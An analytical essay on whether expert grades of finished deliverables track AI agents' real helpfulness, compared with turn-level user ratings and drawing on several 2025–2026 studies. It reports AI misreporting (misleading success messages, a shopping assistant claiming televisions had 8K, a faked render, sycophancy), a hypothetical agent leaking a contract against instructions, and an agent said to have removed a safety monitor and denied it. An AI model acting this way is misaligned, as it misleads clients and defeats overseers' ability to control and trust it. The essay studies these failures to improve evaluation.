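If grades reliably tracked outcome value, researchers could convert one into the other. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Joules-to-GDP*, using GDPval's 220 published tasks, to compare the value of AI models' work with the energy they use. When a model won or tied against a professional, they credited it with the professional's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation, and when it lost, with nothing. The open model GLM 5.2 was credited with an average of $74.19 per task, or $72.27 after subtracting the cost of running it.

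This method can't show whether grades predict value, because it calculates value from the grades. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did the grading. In 23 of 32 comparisons, it agreed with human experts on whether GLM 5.2 had won or tied.

The $72.27 also leaves out the cost of review. At $86 per review, a client who paid for one every time could lose about $14 per task. This comparison is rough because the two studies average the tasks differently, but it shows that the cost of checking can easily use up everything an agent appears to earn.

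In a second test, Zeinali and colleagues let the professionals use AI. The professionals finished about 23% faster, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their deliverables only about half as often as before. The model's net value per unit of energy fell by 70%, although its deliverables were the same. An agent that saves a client a day's wages compared with an unaided accountant may save very little once the accountant also uses an agent.

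## Whole deliverables compared with single turns

An expert's grade is only a rough guide to what a client gains from finished work, but a turn-level preference may be a worse one. No published study seems to have compared the two on the same work. Indirect evidence suggests that grading the whole deliverable better reflects what the client gains when the brief states the client's needs and the grader can check the work against its sources. Turn-level rating works better when much of the job is finding out what the client needs.

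The argument for grading the whole deliverable has four steps:

1. The client gains or loses from the finished work, not from the conversation that led to it.
2. Small errors add up over a long job, so a series of good turns can still end in a bad result.
3. Someone who rates one turn can't see the errors add up.
4. An expert with enough time and the finished files can.

### Value outside the finished file

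A student who asks for help with an essay may end up with an excellent essay and learn nothing, so the conversation matters more than the file. In other cases, the client wants the agent to stop before finishing. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 74 tasks on websites and had another model play the users. One simulated user, a retired person hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The model MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and stopped. The automatic check failed it because no offer had gone out, but the simulated user rated the work 5 out of 5.

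The finished file also doesn't show how much work went into it. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) compared different points in archived and simulated work sessions with AI and found that final quality was identical in 2,320 of 2,537 valid comparisons. In those cases, quality alone couldn't show which version had taken more computation. It also doesn't show how much effort the client put in, since a client who corrected an agent ten times may receive the same spreadsheet as one who never had to.

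For most paid work, though, the finished file is what matters. A company that orders a financial model needs the model to be right, whether getting it was pleasant or tedious.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job takes *k* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If it never corrects a mistake, its chance of finishing without an error is *p<sup>k</sup>*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time.

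But agents do correct mistakes. If the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors before it delivers, then

$$P(\text{flawless}) = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^k$$

With *p* at 99% and *r* at 80%, the chance of flawless work rises from 37% to 82%. Repair weakens the claim that errors add up, but it strengthens the case for looking at the result, because two agents that make equally many mistakes per step can differ greatly in how often their finished work is right.

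In records from real users, errors add up over many turns, but more slowly than they would if each turn failed independently. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent. The agent failed to deliver on 3.6% of turns, and these failures affected 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users. Users averaged about 7.5 turns each, so independent failures spread evenly over users would have affected about 24% of them. Failures evidently cluster, with some users having several and most having none.

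*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated conversations. Each contained a vague request and two follow-ups that an agent had to answer using online tools. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, resolved 69.6% of the requests, but it resolved all three in only 39.8% of conversations. If its failures had been independent, it would have resolved all three in about 34% of conversations.

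In those results, the models' ranking by single requests was surprisingly close to their ranking by whole conversations, with a correlation of 0.97. Scoring requests separately was therefore nearly as good a way to rank the models as judging whole conversations, as long as the judge considered whether each response met the user's need. However, the three requests were fairly separate. In a financial model, one wrong assumption affects every later sheet, so scores for individual parts would probably be a weaker guide to the quality of the whole.

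### What a rater can see

The *ToolTurns* rankings changed much more when models were judged on the quality of their conversations instead of their success. Gholami and colleagues scored each conversation for qualities such as consistency, efficiency and relevance, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the models' success. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score and the second-lowest success rate. It used the tools sparingly and wrote coherent answers, but often didn't resolve the request. AI models did the judging, although they agreed substantially with human annotators on whether a request had succeeded.

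People who read a whole conversation can make the same mistake. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had a panel of three people rate 150 conversations between AI customer-service agents and simulated customers. The researchers checked whether the agent had done what the customer needed, mainly by looking at the shop's or airline's database. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel found satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not predict success. One conversation that broke off mid-task got 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating for any agent the team had deliberately impaired.

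An AI judge did better when it could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it judged. A judge without that information did no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures. The better judge also had different instructions, which prioritized following company policy and resolving the problem, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

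These results suggest that how much work a rater sees matters less than whether they can check it. Someone rating a single turn could open the spreadsheet and trace the figure the agent just entered, while someone grading the whole deliverable could skim it and pass it. In practice, experts who grade finished files usually have the sources and an hour or more, while people who rate chat replies have neither, so whole-deliverable grading tends to be better. But even experts with nearly two hours miss most of the major errors in a research paper, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, so the advantage is smaller than the four-step argument implies.

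### The case for rating turns

A user who rates the agent's work knows things that no outside expert does. A charity director, for example, knows which donor will read the report and what that donor dislikes. The director can tell the agent this on the second turn, before it spends six hours on the wrong version, while a grader who finds the problem at the end can only mark the work down.

Turn-level ratings are also cheap. Suppose each of a user's choices between two agents' replies favours the more helpful agent 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 21 such choices would be right about 83% of the time. In the simple model used earlier, one GDPval expert, whose review costs $86, is right about as often. The 83% figure depends on the choices being independent, but one user's 21 choices will share that user's tastes and misunderstandings.

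A repeated request is a fairly good sign that the previous answer didn't work, even when the user doesn't rate anything. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, users repeated a request in 16.7% of sessions with two turns and 35.3% of those with five or more.

The strongest argument for judging single turns is that the main tests of finished work leave out much of what a helpful person does. A good consultant may spend the first meeting finding out that the client's problem isn't the one described in the email. GDPval's briefs supply the full context, and the Remote Labor Index tells agents not to ask for clarification, so neither test gives an agent credit for asking a good question.

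The missing context matters: GPT-5 did worse on GDPval tasks when the briefs were shortened to 42% of their length. Patwardhan and colleagues ran that experiment on an earlier set of tasks, so its results can't be compared with GDPval's main scores. GPT-5 also had no one to ask for the missing details, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost quality an agent could recover through conversation.

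*PersonaCUABench* comes closer to answering that question, and the results are discouraging. When simulated users made requests in their own words, agents could ask questions but met 44.1% of a task's requirements on average, compared with 68.9% when they had the original instructions. When Li and colleagues forced one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Across all nine models, only 24% of the agents' questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out.

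In 59.9% of the cases in which an agent did worse than on the original instructions, it had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong. Only 17.1% of these cases were due entirely to requirements that the user never raised. So even with vague requests, a large part of helpfulness is doing the work correctly, which a grader can check at the end. Real users may leave out more than simulated ones, which would make it more valuable for an agent to ask good questions.

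### What one round of feedback adds

Feedback on a draft seems to help more than a compulsory question. In *UpBench*, the test built from Upwork jobs, freelancers commented on each requirement that an agent's work didn't meet, and then the agent tried again.

| Model | Jobs completed at first attempt | After one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
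| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Grading only the first attempt would not have shown the improvement. It would also have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro just ahead of GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was slightly more useful to a client willing to comment once.

Yi and colleagues don't report a comparison in which agents tried again without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. The comments were also unusually helpful, since they went through the same requirements used to decide the final mark. A real client might say only that the report "isn't quite there yet".

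Feedback costs money, too. Yi and colleagues compare two ways of doing a job by their costs, *c*, and success rates, *s*. The more expensive way is worth it if the value of a successful job is above

$$V^* = \frac{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

If a round of feedback adds $15 to the average cost of a job, giving Claude Sonnet 4 that feedback is worthwhile only on jobs worth more than about $130. For a $35 translation, the client would do better to take the first attempt or hire a person.

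### Ratings before and after the consequences

A user who rates a reply has to guess how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives an AI system an incentive to make the future look better than it is. In simplified form, their argument compares two ratings:

$$\text{rating before} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad \text{rating after} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

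*U(s)* is what the user gains if the facts turn out to be *s*. A user who gives a rating before the outcome is known averages *U(s)* over their own beliefs, *b*, so the assistant can raise the rating by making those beliefs more optimistic. When ratings come after the outcome, the average is over what actually happens, *P*, which the assistant can't change by describing it differently.

The team tested this with shopping assistants. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the assistant which models offer it. The researchers trained one version of a small language model on ratings given as soon as the shopper had decided, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. They call the second method hindsight simulation. In both cases, a larger AI model played the shopper and gave the ratings.

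Then 200 people each used one of the two assistants and rated it twice, before and after learning whether the product was suitable. "True utility" is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
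| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the first row would have thought the assistants were equally good. On average, people would have been better off buying nothing than following the advice of the assistant trained on immediate ratings. In one example, an assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

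This is good evidence against relying on immediate ratings, but it isn't direct evidence for grading whole deliverables, because both groups rated the complete interaction, just at different times. An expert who grades a market report on the day it arrives is also predicting how useful it will be. The expert should predict better than a shopper who can't see the product details, but an overly optimistic report could still mislead the expert, so hindsight would improve both kinds of rating.

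Li and colleagues also collected ratings before and after a check. In 800 failed tasks that required an action on a website, simulated users believed the job was done 56% of the time when the agent reported back, and 27% of the time after they saw what had changed on the site. Some of this fall is misleading, because the second rating also penalised agents that had stopped when the user told them to. But where an agent had failed for other reasons, a misleading final message made users more likely to think it had succeeded (55%, against 41% when the message was accurate).

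### Agreeable replies

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them when criticism would help them more. Several experiments have found that people like sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

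*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agreeable assistant helps people as much as one that corrects them. Twenty-four novices debugged two machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in their finished work.

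The evidence from writing is less worrying. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of the same model given different instructions. In separate tests, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time after a user pushed back, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. People who discussed policy questions with these assistants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. But when other participants used the assistants for feedback on emails, the final emails were about equally good in every group. An AI model graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy for better feedback to matter. The instructions also changed the assistants' tone, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than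 the disagreement itself.

This problem has already affected products. Bo and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked disempowering them. The paper suggests that this may be a weakness of training on short-term preferences, or may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

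Flattery is less likely to sway expert graders than the client, because the agent hasn't been talking to the graders. An accountant checking the client's cash flow won't be influenced by praise for the client's idea. But flattery can also affect the content of the deliverable. For example, a sales forecast that confirms the client's hopes may seem reasonable to a grader who has no independent figures to compare it with.

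### Two market reports

Suppose Lena's company makes garden saunas, and she is deciding whether to open a showroom in Copenhagen. She asks two agents for "a report on the Danish sauna market".

The friendly agent asks what she will use the report for and learns about the showroom. It sends clear updates, thanks her for her comments and delivers a report on whether a showroom would be profitable. But it misreads sales of 75 million Danish kroner (about €10 million) as €75 million, so its recommendation to open the showroom is wrong.

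The curt agent asks no questions and answers Lena's messages in three or four words. Its report is accurate and well sourced, but it deals mostly with saunas for hotels and gyms, so it doesn't help her with the showroom.

| Who judges | Friendly agent, wrong currency | Curt agent, wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, choosing between replies | Preferred | Rejected |
| Expert with the brief who doesn't trace the figures | Passes, or loses marks for straying from the brief | Passes |
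| Expert with the brief who traces the figures | Fails | Passes |
| Expert who traces the figures and has talked to Lena | Fails, but is easy to repair | Fails |
| Lena, a year later | May have lost the cost of a showroom | Has lost an afternoon |

When Lena chooses between replies, she rewards the agent that could do her the most harm. The careful expert who has only the brief to judge by avoids that mistake but passes a report she can't use. In customer service, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) separates satisfaction with the agent from satisfaction with the outcome, so a curt agent who solves the problem can score high on the outcome. Separating the two would help less here, because on the day the reports arrive, Lena thinks the friendly agent has solved her problem.

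Which report is worth more depends on whether anyone notices the currency error. Suppose a correct report is worth €5,000 to Lena and an unnecessary showroom would cost her €100,000. If someone catches the error with probability *d*, and the repair costs next to nothing, the friendly agent's report is worth on average

$$5{,}000\,d - 100{,}000\,(1-d)$$

This is above zero only if *d* is more than about 95%. At 60%, roughly the share of errors that spreadsheet inspectors find, Lena loses €37,000 on average. The curt agent's report is worth about zero, which is much better than that loss. If the wrong decision would cost her only €2,000, the friendly agent's report is worth having if *d* is above 29%.

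The friendly agent's one valuable step was to ask what the report was for. An agent that asked this and also took the curt agent's care over figures would have produced the report Lena needed. Someone grading the finished file can't credit the question without knowing what she needed. Lena can credit it in her ratings, but she also gives credit for the thanks and the cheerful updates.

### The missing experiment

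The nearest thing to a direct comparison is *From Tasks to Turns*, which assesses some of the same sessions both turn by turn and from first to last checkpoint. But it measures how much work people contributed, not how much the agent helped them. A study that settled the question could work like this:

1. Several hundred clients bring jobs that they really need done, and each works with an agent for as long as the job takes.
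2. Whenever the agent addresses the client, the client sees two possible replies and picks the better one. The session continues with one of the two at random, so that researchers can later see whether the preferred replies led to better results.
3. Experts grade the finished deliverable blind against a professional's. Half of them have only the brief, and half have also talked to the client.
4. Three months later, the client reports whether they used the work, how long they spent checking and fixing it, and what it gained or cost them. Other experts redo a sample of the jobs from scratch to look for errors that nobody noticed.

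The researchers could then see which ratings best predicted outcome value. About 300 jobs would usually be enough to distinguish a measure that correlates with the outcome at 0.5 from one that correlates at 0.3. Three expert grades per job would cost about $77,000 at GDPval's $86 per review, plus the cost of the professionals' work and the follow-up.

The clients should also grade the finished work, and some experts should rate single turns. This would avoid a weakness of the existing evidence, in which users or crowdworkers usually rate turns and experts usually grade deliverables. If experts predicted outcomes better than clients even from single turns, their expertise would matter more than seeing the whole deliverable. If clients predicted outcomes as well as experts once they had the finished files, a developer could save most of the $77,000 by asking clients instead.

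## Whether good work is the same as good help

Under the candidate definition, an agent has helped its client if and only if experts approve its work. Because the definition measures helpfulness by the rate of approval, one odd job can't refute it. But it has a problem if graders regularly count a certain kind of job as a success when it didn't help the client, or as a failure when it did.

### A brief that asks for the wrong thing

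Suppose a museum asks an agent for a plan to move its ticket desk because visitors are queuing out of the door. The files include a card reader log, which shows that each payment takes over a minute. A $300 replacement reader would clear the queue. The agent instead delivers an excellent floor plan with a schedule and a budget of $40,000. An expert compares it with a professional designer's plan for the same move and calls it a tie. The museum moves the desk, but the queue is as long as before because payments are still slow.

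A helpful agent would have mentioned the card reader. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character and behaviour it wants from its models, treats this as part of helpfulness. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them.

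An expert can reward an agent for including such a warning in the deliverable, but not for asking a question before starting work, because neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index allows one. Reviewing the briefs doesn't solve the problem either. GDPval's reviewers checked that a colleague could complete each task from the material provided, and the museum's brief would pass that check because any competent designer could complete it.

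If the museum has its own reasons for moving the desk, the agent should plan the move. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) compared the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. So the agent's mistake was to plan the move without mentioning the card reader.

### Steps the client ruled out

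An agent can also produce excellent work in a way the client has forbidden. Suppose a law firm wants a contract translated into German and says that the text must not leave the firm's computers. The agent pastes the contract into a public translation website and returns a flawless translation. A grader who sees only the brief and the translation has no reason to mark it down.

Agents do sometimes take steps like this. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A finished spreadsheet would show neither the removal nor the denial.

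The 2025 Model Spec required the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covered what the agent was allowed to do and spend, and when it had to pause for approval. The agent had to stay within that scope even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. If it couldn't finish the job within those limits, it had to tell the user and ask for wider permission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI has since let users override its rule on controlling side effects. Whether a step is acceptable can therefore depend on the client. To judge a step, a grader needs a record of what the agent did and a list of what the client allowed. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that platforms keep such a list in a structured form, with entries for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time. Graders could compare this list with the agent's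 log and fail any job that broke the limits, even if the file was good.

When a forbidden step hurts an outsider, a defender of this definition can fairly call it a failure of harmlessness, which the 2021 account kept separate from helpfulness. But the agent in this example broke its own client's instruction, which is a failure of helpfulness.

### Guesses that look like facts

Suppose an agent writes a report with 20 figures and has to guess two of them because a scan is unreadable. If each figure takes ten minutes to check and the agent marks its guesses, the client can check them in 20 minutes. If it doesn't mark them, the client has to spend 200 minutes checking every figure or take the risk. When both guesses are right, the two reports contain the same numbers, and a grader may well prefer the one without caveats because it reads better. GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render hid a similar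 gap by looking finished.

Both developers consider this a failure. Askell and colleagues want Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and express no more or less confidence than it has. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty, under the Model Spec OpenAI published in October 2026, includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

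Graders can see whether a report includes caveats, but they can't tell from one report whether the agent's confidence is justified. Writing "figures may vary" under every table gives the client no useful information. Testers could ask agents to state their confidence in each important figure, then check across many deliverables whether roughly 70% of the figures given 70% confidence are right.

### An early report that the job can't be done

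Graders will prefer almost any professional's finished work to a message saying "I can't read these scans, so you'll need a person". In the instructions for their own GDPval-AA grader, Zeng and colleagues explicitly class missing or unusable deliverables as "substantive failures".

The rule is partly fair. Professionals completed every task in GDPval, so an agent that calls one impossible is wrong, though it may be right that it can't do the task itself. Graders also need to penalise agents that promise work and don't deliver it, as Patwardhan and colleagues found Gemini and Grok frequently did. But the rule also gives zero to agents that honestly report they couldn't do the work.

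The difference matters a great deal to the client. In the GDPval team's calculation, trying GPT-5 first saves only about 44 minutes per task, because the professional has to review every deliverable, including the 61% that lose. Suppose GPT-5 knew which jobs it would lose and said so instead of delivering. The professional would review only the other 39%, and the average time would be

$$T = M + wR + (1-w)H = 4.5 + 0.39 \times 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 293 \text{ minutes}$$

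The saving rises from 44 minutes to about 111, while the win rate stays at 39%. The real gain would be smaller because no agent can identify its limits perfectly, but the win-or-tie rate wouldn't reflect any of it.

The usual scoring also discourages candour. If a doubtful deliverable has a chance *p* of passing, submitting it earns *p* on average, and an honest report earns nothing. An agent trained on that score should always submit something. Testers could change this by subtracting a penalty *k* for each failed deliverable and leaving honest reports at zero. Submitting then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if

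$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1, the agent should deliver only when it is more likely than not to pass. With a penalty of 3, it needs a 75% chance. Honest reports should still score zero, because an agent could otherwise earn points by declining every job.

### A rough budget for a dollar

A volunteer planning a street party wants to know whether it will cost closer to $500 or $5,000. An agent charges $1 for a rough budget. An event planner would get quotes from suppliers and charge $175, about the value of the median published GDPval task. If the rough budget is worth $20 to her and the planner's is worth $30, she gains $19 by using the agent and would lose $145 by hiring the planner.

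An expert who compared the two budgets would call the agent's worse, so the job would count as a failure. The method Zeinali and colleagues use to turn grades into dollars would count it as a small loss, equal to the cost of producing the agent's budget.

The definition can cover this case. A competent professional whom the volunteer asked for a five-minute estimate would also produce something rough, and the agent might match that. Testers would have to state in the brief that a rough version will do and add a reference deliverable made with the same effort. The extra reference would take only minutes to make.

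A rough draft also fits Anthropic's account, provided the agent is open about its limits. Askell and colleagues object to Claude passing off deliberately weaker work as its best, and to Claude doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why.

### How developers describe helpfulness

Askell and colleagues list five things Claude should pay attention to in order to be helpful. The table uses their examples and adds what an expert could see in a finished deliverable.

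| Element | Example | What a graded deliverable can show |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate request | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from | Most of it, if the brief is clear |
| Deeper goals | Pointing out other bugs while fixing one | Warnings that the agent gives, but not whether it understood a goal that the brief leaves out |
| Unstated standards | Not switching to a different programming language | Standards that the whole profession shares, but not one client's private preferences |
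| Autonomy | Fixing a bug the way the user wants, after voicing any concerns | Whether the agent followed choices stated in the brief, but not which decisions it made without asking |
| Wellbeing | Noticing that a user is stressed because they may lose their job | Almost nothing |

Expert grading works best for checking whether work meets the immediate request and shared professional standards. Experts may be better than the client at judging whether it meets those standards, since the client may not know what a sound contract normally contains.

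OpenAI organises its current Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models must do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. Care is the closest of the five values to the candidate definition, because it includes following professional norms and doing work people can rely on. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A grader can see a little of that, for example in a spreadsheet whose formulas the client can follow and change.

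These accounts cover far more than a grade does, but a buyer can't use either to tell how helpful a model is, because both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of them. The companies also leave the difficult trade-offs to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Expert grading at least produces a result that could reflect badly on the developer.

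### When expert and client disagree

Whether the client or an expert is the better judge of a deliverable depends on the work. Suppose a widow asks for a funeral programme, and the agent copies the purple Comic Sans lettering from her husband's old party invitations. She is moved by it, and she is a better judge of it than a designer, who would probably mark it down. But if a café owner is delighted with a floor plan that has no fire exit, the architect who fails it is the better judge.

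The case for letting the client judge the work is that they pay for it, live with the result and know what it is for. Also, if a few designers' verdicts trained an agent with millions of users, those designers would have broad influence over taste. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar point about morality, saying that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

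The argument for expert grading is that clients hire professionals largely because they can't judge the work themselves. The home seller who asked only about two sale dates, for example, wouldn't have known that a deadline was missing.

Many of these disputes become easier to settle if the expert gives an opinion before the client decides. The designer tells the widow that the lettering looks unprofessional, and she keeps it anyway. The architect tells the café owner about the fire exit, and he presumably sends the plan back. OpenAI wants its models to treat users similarly. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a model should point out consequences users may have overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision already made.

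If the café owner still doesn't want a fire exit, the architect's verdict against the plan should stand, because customers would bear the risk. But that verdict is then based on harm to other people, and the plan may still be exactly the help the owner wanted.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the real client with an imagined reasonable one. In 2025, OpenAI similarly told its models to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, but only when instructions were ambiguous, and users could override that assumption by saying what they wanted. The index's evaluators have no client to correct them, so they could reject the widow's programme because most people would reject it.

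Sometimes a model has two clients who want different things. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a company has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give only hints. A student wants the full solution to a problem that asks for the dimensions of a garden with an area of 40 square metres and a length 3 metres greater than its width. The company's instruction has priority, so the model should help the student set up the equation. An expert who graded only the answer would give full marks to "5 metres by 8 metres", and the student would probably agree.

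### Measuring only delegated work

A defender can accept most of these objections and still use the grades. They might say that the grades don't measure tutoring, but that agents with higher scores are generally more helpful when a client hands over a brief and takes back a file. Other tests can cover the kinds of help the grades miss. OpenAI, for example, has a separate set of tests (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) for how well models follow its Model Spec.

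This reply works well for the rough budget. An agent that makes better professional budgets probably makes better rough ones too, so the scores would rank agents correctly even though the volunteer's job is counted as a failure.

The argument is less convincing for briefs that contain mistakes, because clients delegate those too. Testers could deliberately include such briefs, like the one in the museum example, and count how many agents mention the card reader.

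An agent's helpfulness also depends on whether it reports honestly on its work or hides its guesses. Of two agents with the same 39% win rate, one could save a professional 44 minutes and the other 111, depending on how well each recognizes its limits and whether it discloses them. Win-or-tie rates would still track helpfulness if the agents that did the best work were also the most candid, but the rates can't show whether that is true.

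Separate tests of conduct would help detect forbidden steps, but they wouldn't measure how often an agent does good work without breaking the rules. Suppose experts pass 85% of an agent's deliverables, and in another test it stays within its limits on 95% of jobs. If both rates hold for the same set of jobs, the agent could do good work within its limits on anywhere from 80% to 85% of them. The figure will be near 80% if the agent mostly breaks rules to finish jobs it would otherwise fail. Testers can find the true figure only by checking both the work and the agent's log for each job.
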